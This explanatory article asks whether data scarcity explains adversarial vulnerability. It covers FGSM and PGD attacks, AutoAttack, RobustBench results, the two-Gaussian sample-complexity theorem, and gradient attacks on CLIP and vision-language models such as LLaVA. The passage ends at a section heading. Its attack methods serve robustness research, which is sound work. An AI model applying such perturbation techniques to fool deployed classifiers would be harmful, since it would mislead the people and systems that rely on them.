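# Whether data scarcity explains adversarial vulnerability in practice

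## Adversarial examples and the shortfall in robust accuracy

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of machine-learning models to fail on inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately altered. Neural networks are models with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to labelled examples. They classify ordinary photographs almost perfectly, yet an attacker can usually make them fail with changes that people do not notice. One of several proposed explanations is that learning a classifier that withstands such changes takes far more examples than learning one that is only accurate, and that existing datasets are too small. Most of the evidence on whether this holds in practice comes from image classification, where researchers have scaled and measured the data most carefully.

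### A panda that becomes a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within some small limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the image classifier GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda, which it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

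The attack works because of which pixels it raises and which it lowers. A network's loss measures how badly its output fits the correct label, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes the fit worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel in that direction at once. For a single linear unit with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing each input by ε in this way shifts the output by ε*mn*. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so if ε is 0.03 and every weight has size 0.1, the shift is about 9. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too linearly, an explanation that does not involve the number of training images.

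Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) represents it as a set *S* of allowed perturbations. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and ship, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Its usual limit is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8 in either direction. This limit is a convention that roughly stands in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues called for more comprehensive notions of similarity.

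Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the threat model. Because an untried attack could succeed where these failed, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small, which turns the task into a min-max problem:

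$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, δ the perturbation and *L* the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

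$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge of it. A common recipe on CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of 2/255, so a pixel that keeps moving the same way reaches the 8/255 limit after four steps and stays there while the remaining steps adjust the others. Training then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as usual and repeats the process with the next batch.

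To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot exclude isolated worse points that gradients fail to reach. The method also requires much more compute than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary one.

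### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the attacks are equally strong. AutoAttack, the standard test, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square, which uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) illustrates why one attack is not enough. A face classifier with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square, 16.9% under the smallest-change attack, 0.9% under either PGD version, and 0% under all four together.

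RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy under fixed threat models. It tests each model with AutoAttack, also accepts stronger attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular model, and uses the lowest resulting accuracy for the ranking. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to an existing robust network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would rank first on that figure. A tailored attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

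The leaderboard excludes models that use randomness or run an optimization loop when they classify. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) says they are excluded because tailored attacks frequently break such defences and testing them properly takes more care and computation.

### How large the shortfall is

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The best listed model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. At least one later model has passed it. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack (one of its tables has 74.94%). The model is a vision transformer, which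 relates patches of an image to one another, while the earlier leaders were convolutional networks. An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard does not list it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Shortfall from 100% | Shortfall from own clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 100 points | 94.78 points |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 55.96 points | 43.10 points |
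| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29 points | 19.97 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 25.03 points | 20.79 points |

The last two rows show why a robustness shortfall needs a stated target. The newer model has a smaller shortfall measured from 100%, but a slightly larger one measured from its own clean accuracy, because its clean accuracy rose more than its robust accuracy did. 100% is not obviously the right target, since some attacked images no longer recognizably show their original class. Using a model's own clean accuracy understates the shortfall if adversarial training has lowered that accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, put the clean accuracy of the best ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model at 99.5%, about six points above that of the best listed robust model.

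Higher robust accuracy has been reported under different evaluation rules. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized defence that uses no adversarial training, against a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness. The result would be striking if it held up, but the test is different and RobustBench excludes this class of defence. Progress looks slow among conventional models. The best CIFAR-10 result from Huang and colleagues in 2026, with a smaller transformer, was 72.03%.

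These figures also come from the best models. Bunzel found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, published from 2018 to 2024, average 53.44% robust accuracy. The shortfall is larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best model that RobustBench lists has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 splits the same number of images among 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. But its classes are also more alike, so a smaller perturbation is enough to turn one into another. Comparing the two datasets cannot separate this effect from that of scarcity.

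### Two puzzles that often get merged

Discussions of adversarial vulnerability tend to conflate two questions that may have different answers. The first is why ordinary training gives almost no robustness. The second is why adversarial training, which explicitly targets robustness, still leaves about a quarter of the test images open to attack.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* also reports 0% robust accuracy after ordinary training, for face classifiers with about 95% clean accuracy and at nearly the same perturbation limit as for CIFAR-10. The most immediate reason is the training objective. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that standard supervised training does not specify resistance to adversarial examples. The loss covers only the unmodified training images. Two networks can fit those images equally well but behave quite differently when the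 images are slightly changed, and the objective does not favour the more stable network.

Changing the training objective can greatly improve robustness even with the same training data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed with the one-step method from the panda example. After adversarial training, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2%. A one-step attack is weak by current standards, so 17.9% understates the remaining vulnerability, but adversarial training still helped far more than random noise. Adversarial training also helped on CIFAR-10, where the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with no images beyond the standard training set, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench.

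The 0% figure alone is poor evidence for data scarcity, because the same 50,000 images can yield at least 44% robust accuracy when the training objective includes the attack. Ordinary training on a vastly larger dataset might still produce a robust model, but only experiments at that scale can settle this.

The other puzzle is why robust accuracy falls short even when models are trained on the right objective. Robust accuracy on the leaderboard has climbed from 44% to 74% as training sets, models and computing budgets grew. A scarcity explanation has to account for the remaining 26 points. Of these, 6.32 points come from images that the best listed model gets wrong without an attack, and 19.97 come from images that it gets wrong only after someone perturbs them.

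### Splitting the error in two

A simple identity helps to locate the remaining failures:

$$\text{robust test error} = \text{robust training error} + \text{robust generalization gap}$$

Robust test error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Robust training error is the share of training images on which an attacker can still fool the finished model. The gap is the difference between the two, so by definition robust test error equals robust training error plus the gap. This split is useful because training error and the gap point to different causes.

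Robust test error alone does not show why a network is vulnerable. Suppose two networks each have a robust accuracy of 60%, and so a robust test error of 40% (the numbers here are invented). An attacker can fool the first on only 10% of its training images. The gap between its robust test and training errors is 30 points, because the resistance it learned on the training images does not carry over to new ones. The second network has a robust training error of 35%, so its gap is 5 points. It fails even on images it was trained on with the correct labels, and more images of the same kind are unlikely to fix that.

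Data scarcity most directly affects the gap between robust training and test error. With few examples, a network can fit peculiarities of its training set that do not hold elsewhere, and a larger sample makes this less likely. But more data can also raise the training error, because a network of fixed size that could resist attacks on nearly all of 50,000 images may not be able to do so for 5 million. In the first network above, the robust training error might rise from 10% to 18% while the robust test error falls from 40% to 22%. The gap would then shrink by 26 points, from 30 to 4, but the robust test error would fall by only 18.

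This holds more generally, under an idealization. Suppose that training always finds the network with the lowest robust error on its training images, among all networks of a given design. Write *E*\* for the lowest robust error that the design can reach on the whole population of images. Then, on average over training sets,

$$E_{\text{train}} \le E^{*} \le E_{\text{test}}$$

The left side holds because the network chosen to fit the training set does at least as well on that set as the network that is best for the population. The right side holds because no network of that design does better than *E*\* on the population. More data pushes the two errors towards *E*\* from opposite sides, so the gap between them is an upper bound on what more data can gain for that design. Real training does not find the exact optimum, so the bound is only approximate, but it is still a useful first check on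 any claim that data is the bottleneck.

For adversarial training, the gap is not zero. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tracked a network during PGD training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the learning rate, which controls the size of parameter updates, first dropped at epoch 100 (the 100th pass through the training set). It then declined as training continued. Huang and colleagues describe the same pattern, called robust overfitting, as a fall in test robustness while the training loss keeps decreasing and clean accuracy stays stable. The finite training set is an obvious possible cause, but the size of the gap also depends on when training stops. A gap measured at the end of a long run can therefore overstate how much of the error more images would remove.

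Robust training error is ambiguous when most of the training images are synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images from a generative model, so training error could mean error on those images or on the original 50,000. If it is measured on the synthetic images, the gap between training and test error also reflects any mismatch between generated images and real photographs.

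## The argument that robust learning needs more data

The gap between robust training and test error looks like an ordinary statistical problem, for which the usual remedy is more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the standard version of this argument in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They constructed a simple task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, and proved that learning a robust one can take many more, whatever the algorithm. In other words, robust learning can have a much larger sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

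### The two-Gaussian model

The task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input is a list of *d* numbers, which could stand for the pixel values of an image. Each label *y* is equally likely, and the input *x* then follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in *d* dimensions):

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^{2} I)$$

The vector θ is the average input of class +1, and −θ is the average input of class −1. Every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, so the data form two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The learner has to estimate θ from *n* labelled examples. The attacker may change each coordinate of a new input by at most ε, as in the l-infinity threat model for CIFAR-10.

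Schmidt and colleagues gave θ a length of √*d*, so that a typical coordinate has size 1, and let the noise σ grow in proportion to *d*^(1/4). With that much noise, a single coordinate reveals little about the class, but thousands of coordinates together settle it. They proved the following, where *c* and *c*′ are constants that do not depend on *d*:

- **Clean accuracy.** One example is enough. The classifier *w* = *yx*, which labels a new input by the sign of *w*·*x*, has an error of at most 1% with high probability.
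- **Robust accuracy, sufficient data.** With *n* ≥ *c*ε²√*d* examples, the average of *yx* over the sample has a robust error of at most 1%, for ε up to 1/4 (for very small ε, one example is again enough).
- **Robust accuracy, necessary data.** With *n* ≤ *c*′ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer does as well.

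Robust learning therefore needs on the order of ε²√*d* examples, up to a logarithmic factor. At a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of coordinates roughly doubles the number of examples needed. The lower bound holds for any amount of computing power and any network, because it comes from how little information the sample contains. Schmidt and colleagues did not specify the constants, so the theorem gives a rate of growth and not a number of images for CIFAR-10. The result also depends on the distribution of the data. In a similar model with binary inputs, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs no extra examples to be robust, and a similar thresholding step also helps on MNIST.

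### Why no algorithm can avoid the lower bound

The proof uses the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ. Let *z* be the best estimate of θ after *n* examples, which is the sample average shrunk towards zero to allow for noise. Given only the sample, a new input of class +1 follows a distribution centred on *z*, and one of class −1 follows a distribution of the same shape centred on −*z*. If the attacker subtracts *z* from every input of class +1 and adds *z* to every input of class −1, both distributions are centred on the origin and no classifier can tell them apart.

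The attacker can do this only if no coordinate of *z* is larger than ε. With few examples, *z* is small because the noise forces a lot of shrinkage. If the coordinates of θ are themselves random with standard deviation 1, as the lower bound assumes, each coordinate of *z* has standard deviation √(*n*/(σ² + *n*)). The largest of *d* such coordinates is roughly √(2 log *d*) times as big. The attack therefore fits within the limit when

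$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^{2}+n}}\;\sqrt{2\log d}\;\le\;\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n \le \frac{\varepsilon^{2}\sigma^{2}}{2\log d}$$

Since σ² grows like √*d*, this gives the theorem's ε²√*d*/log *d*. Once the sample is large enough that some coordinates of *z* exceed ε, the attacker can no longer merge the clouds.

This attack uses the same perturbation for every input of a class, and the attacker does not need to know the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that the model thus reproduces the familiar finding that an adversarial perturbation made for one network often fools others.

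### A worked example

Take *d* = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let every coordinate of θ be 1. Let σ be 3.72, half of 3,072^(1/4), and let ε be 0.5, so the attacker can move each coordinate halfway from its class average to zero. The learner uses the sample mean, *w* = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

For a new input of class +1, the score *w*·*x* is normally distributed with mean *w*·θ and standard deviation σ‖*w*‖₂, where ‖*w*‖₂ is the length of *w*. The attacker lowers the score as far as possible by moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers it by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

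$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right)$$

Class −1 gives the same figures by symmetry. Each weight equals 1 plus noise with standard deviation *s* = σ/√*n*. In a typical draw, *w*·θ is therefore about 3,072, and the two norms are about

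$$\lVert w\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d\,(1+s^{2})}, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_1 = d\left[s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-1/(2s^{2})} + 2\Phi(1/s) - 1\right]$$

With one example, *s* is 3.72 and the average absolute weight is 3.07. The sum of the absolute weights is then about 9,446, so the attack lowers the score by 4,723, which is more than the 3,072 available. The standard deviation of the score is 794. Clean accuracy is Φ(3,072/794) = Φ(3.87), or 99.99%, while robust accuracy is Φ(−1,651/794) = Φ(−2.08), or about 2%. The same steps give the other rows:

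| Examples | Noise per weight, *s* | Score lost to the attack | Standard deviation of score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | 4,723 | 794 | 99.99% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.63 | 3,454 | 580 | over 99.99% | 26% |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2,601 | 435 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1,933 | 318 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

These are typical values, and individual draws vary. With two examples, about two-thirds of draws give a robust accuracy between 19% and 33%.

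Clean accuracy is high from the start because the errors in the weights mostly cancel on an unmodified input. The errors add up under attack because the attacker matches the sign of every weight, including weights that are mostly noise. More examples average the noise away. A learner who knew θ exactly would lose only 1,536 to the attack and would be robust on almost every input.

The example shows how much data the sample mean needs, but other algorithms might need less. At these values the general lower bound is practically zero even for *n* = 1, because the largest coordinate of *z* would typically be about 0.96, well above ε.

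The learner in this example averages its data, without training against any attack, and ten examples make it robust. If neural networks behaved the same way, more data would make them robust under ordinary training as well as adversarial training.

### Experiments on real images

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks. They adversarially trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost all of the training images correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy on the test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower, so the generalization gap accounted for nearly all of its robust test error. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy reached about 90%. The attack was PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack, but 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time.

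*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images.

To see how robustness depends on sample size, Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. For each subset and attack strength, they recorded the best result over several training settings. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum.

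The SVHN result is more informative than the comparison at equal accuracy. If robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy for any reason, reaching a given robust accuracy takes more images than reaching the same clean accuracy, so that comparison would look much the same if the network were too small or some attacked images were unclassifiable. But robust accuracy kept rising on SVHN after clean accuracy had stopped, which suggests that the network was learning something specific to robustness from the additional images. Still, the curves do not show that robust accuracy would ever catch up.

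### From the theorem to image classifiers

Neither the theorem nor these experiments establish that data scarcity explains the shortfall in robust accuracy. That conclusion needs a longer argument, with roughly these premises:

1. A classifier exists that is both accurate and robust within the threat model, and a neural network can represent it.
2. Training finds a network that is robust on its training images.
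3. The remaining failures on test images are therefore a generalization gap.
4. An amount of data that people could feasibly collect or generate would close this gap.

In the Gaussian model, a robust classifier exists by construction, and the theorem shows that a sample can be too small to learn it from. It is an empirical question whether image classification is similar and how much data would be enough.

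On a strong reading of the argument, all four premises hold and scarcity is the main cause of the shortfall. Schmidt and colleagues made a weaker claim. They proposed that the difficulty of training robust classifiers stems "at least partially" from the larger sample complexity, and that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. If more images raised robust accuracy by ten points and then stopped helping, this weaker claim would still hold, but the strong reading would be wrong.

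They also gave two reasons why the lower bound might not carry over to photographs. One is that real images may have much less noise than the model assumes. This could make a large difference, because halving σ in the worked example raises typical robust accuracy after one training example from 2% to 98%.

Prior knowledge can also replace training examples. The lower bound applies to algorithms that have to work for most possible values of θ, but a good image classifier only has to work for real images. Suppose that all coordinates of θ in the worked example were equal and the learning algorithm was designed to use that fact. It could then average the 3,072 coordinates of a single training example, estimate their common value to within about 0.07, and be robust on practically every input. Convolutional networks already build in some prior knowledge, such as that an object can appear anywhere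 in the picture, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that adding more could help.

Theoretical work since then has not settled how much data real tasks require. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness. They concluded that robust models need more samples than merely accurate ones, but noted that most formal results rely on simple synthetic distributions. For linear classifiers, one of the papers shows that the standard worst-case bound on sample size is the same with and without an attacker. Robustness requires extra data in the Gaussian model because learning without an attacker is unusually easy there. Two other papers prove that unlabelled examples can also supply this extra data in the Gaussian model, although more of them are needed than labelled ones. Later training runs tried this on real images.

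A large generalization gap is also weaker evidence of a data shortage than it seems, because other changes can also shrink the gap. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to a variant of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust gap fell from 42.7 to 26.5 points with no new images. But robust test accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%, and the rest of the reduction came from worse performance on the training images, so a smaller gap does not guarantee a much more robust model.

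### Whether a robust classifier exists

If images of different classes were closer together than the distance an attacker can move an image, no amount of data would produce a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues checked this in four datasets by measuring the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. One of the datasets was Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes of the photograph collection ImageNet. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker's limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is about 0.031.

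| Dataset | Attack radius ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

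The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, then an input that an attacker has moved by less than *r* is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this in which the classifier's scores also change gradually between classes. Their measurements suggest that the attack radii in common use are small enough for such a classifier to exist.

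This supports the first premise, but less strongly than the ratios suggest. An l-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. Most pairs of photographs would differ by at least that much, including two photographs of the same cat. The measurements also cover finite samples, and the smallest distance can fall but not rise as a dataset grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the classes might be closer together in the full population, but argued that such close pairs must be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. The distances also don't show whether a person would still recognize the original class after every permitted change.

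Most importantly, the proof uses the distance to a whole class, which a learner does not know. A training set contains only a sample of cats, and a new cat may be closer to some training dog than to any training cat. Separation between the classes can therefore show that a robust classifier exists, but not that anyone could learn it from 50,000 images.

The benefit of separation for learning is clearest for linear classifiers. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied classes that a flat boundary can separate robustly. When the attack radius leaves no spare room between the classes, only one boundary is fully robust, and the learner needs enough examples near the edges of both classes to find it. For some such distributions, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least order *d*/*n*, while a standard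 method has a clean error of order 1/*n*, where *d* is the dimension and *n* is the number of training examples. But when the classes have an extra margin γ beyond the attack radius, the researchers found an algorithm whose robust error is at most of order Δ²/(γ²*n*), where Δ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not explicitly depend on *d*.

The CIFAR-10 distances are more than three times what robustness requires, but this is not enough to place image classification in the easy regime. The linear result needs a flat boundary with a wide margin relative to the diameter of the data, and such a boundary is unlikely between cats and dogs in pixel space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the favourable bound to kernel classifiers, which draw a flat boundary after transforming the inputs. For these classifiers, the number of examples depends on the margin in the transformed space,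 which cannot be inferred from the pixel distances.

### Whether higher dimension makes robustness harder

The theorem also implies that, with the number of examples fixed, robust learning should get harder as *d* grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that seems well suited to testing this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They took three collections of high-resolution images and shrank each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The collections contained 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds, 15,000 photographs of food, and 17,411 AI-generated images, which the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators. The pictures and the number of training examples stayed the same, while the number of input values per image rose 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000.

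They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences such as adversarial training. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attacker needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This figure for the most robust model fell about 6-fold from the lowest to the highest resolution on the food photographs, and more than 20-fold on the AI-generated images. For the food photographs, the typical change per pixel fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness steps out of 255.

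The direction agrees with the theorem, but data scarcity is not the only explanation, or even the most natural one. In the Gaussian model, every added coordinate brings independent noise and another unknown average to estimate, whereas extra pixels in a photograph mostly repeat their neighbours. A classifier for 400-pixel images could first shrink them to 64 pixels by averaging blocks of pixels, which cannot increase the mean squared size of a perturbation. It would be at least as hard to fool as a classifier trained on the small images, with no additional examples. Higher resolution therefore need not increase the amount of data required, and training seems not to have found a solution that was available to the networks.

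*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proposes a cause that does not involve sample size. Networks usually start with random weights of size about 1/√*d*, which keeps the sum over *d* inputs at a steady scale. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for a linear unit then implies that an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the output by about ε × *d* × 1/√*d* = ε√*d*. The network therefore starts out more vulnerable at higher resolution, and training may not remove the difference.

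They tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. After ordinary training, the networks' sensitivity to small changes still grew in proportion to √*d*. Data scarcity does not predict this growth. In the Gaussian model, copying every coordinate *k* times multiplies *w*·θ, the attacker's effect and the noise in the score by *k*, so the robust accuracy of the sample-mean classifier does not change. Sufficiently strong adversarial training largely removed the dependence on image size, which also suggests that the problem lay in the networks rather than the number of images.

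This does not fully explain the 2026 results, in which the trend persisted in adversarially trained networks. The two experiments differ in their attacks and training methods, and in whether higher resolution adds real detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank photographs from 256 pixels per side and found that adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the small ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

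Dimension also predicts vulnerability poorly when the images differ. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, which gave them 3,136 input values, slightly more than the 3,072 of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier was still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed most of the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs. More complex classes might also take more examples to learn, so this explanation is compatible with data scarcity, but it depends on image complexity rather than the number of pixels. Varying the number of training images at each resolution would test the theorem's prediction more directly, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues kept that number fixed.

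## Ordinary training on very large datasets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but developers now train image models on hundreds of millions or billions. Attackers can still fool these models with changes that people don't notice. A common objection to the scarcity argument is that models trained on this much data should be robust if a lack of data caused adversarial vulnerability.

### Web-scale models under attack

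Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. OpenAI trained the image model CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, over 300 times as many images. CLIP classifies a new picture by finding the closest match among descriptions such as "a photo of a cat".

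CLIP is almost as easy to fool. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports results for a very lenient test, in which each colour value may change by only one brightness step (1/255), an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. CLIP's average robust accuracy over a range of datasets was 17.38% under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 1.74% under AutoAttack.

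Training on captions may even have added a weakness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP on pictures with misleading words written on them and found that CLIP's average accuracy was about 35 points lower than that of standard image classifiers. The words are plainly visible, so this attack falls outside the usual threat models.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP to turn each picture into numbers that a language model can process. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an open model of this kind. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, LLaVA's scores for captioning and answering questions fell to near zero under strong attacks. It did much better with an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale data.

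Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on LLaVA with the ordinary encoder, which made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. The training adjusted the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder, so a likely reason is that the fragile visual features did not change.

Other recent tests also found vulnerabilities, but their results are harder to compare. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it under attack, so higher ordinary accuracy did not bring greater robustness. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers the newer Qwen 2.5-VL and Gemma 3, but it reports text-similarity scores, which can't be converted into robust accuracy. Gradient-based attacks need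 a model's weights, so such tests mostly cover open models rather than the leading commercial ones.

### A comparison of 36 image models

A few fragile models do not show whether extra data helps a little. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a trend across 36 image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. Averaged over six groups of attacks, it followed

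$$\text{attack success (\%)} \approx 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

Each tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points. Over the whole range, the formula gives a fall from about 36% to 23%. If the trend continued, reaching 10% would take some 260 trillion images. A similar formula for model size gives a drop of 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

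Even the 3.2 points probably overstate the effect of data, because developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets. The correlation between the two was 0.59 in this collection. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the drop in attack success per tenfold increase in data shrank to 0.46 points, while the corresponding drop for model size was still 12.53 points. Their fit predicts that going from the smallest dataset to the largest at a fixed model size lowers attack success by only 2 points, compared with 27 points for going from the smallest model to the largest at a fixed dataset size.

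These coefficients do not show how more data would affect a single model, because the 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and image quality. The lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, came from the largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models came close to that rate with about 155 times as many images, collected from the web. Comparisons within one CLIP architecture involve fewer of these differences, and in them the version with more data was almost always more robust. More data therefore probably helps somewhat, but the joint fit can't be used to estimate how much.

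The larger problem is that these attacks are very different from AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues shifted the colours of images, laid semi-transparent patterns over them, inserted other objects, and used existing collections of corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. Most of these changes are easy to see. The attacks were also black-box, meaning they used no knowledge of the model's weights or gradients. A ResNet-50 has no robust accuracy under RobustBench's attacks, yet it withstood about half of these. The study is therefore mainly evidence about distorted and unusual pictures, and Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work.

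### Why unlimited data can leave a classifier fragile

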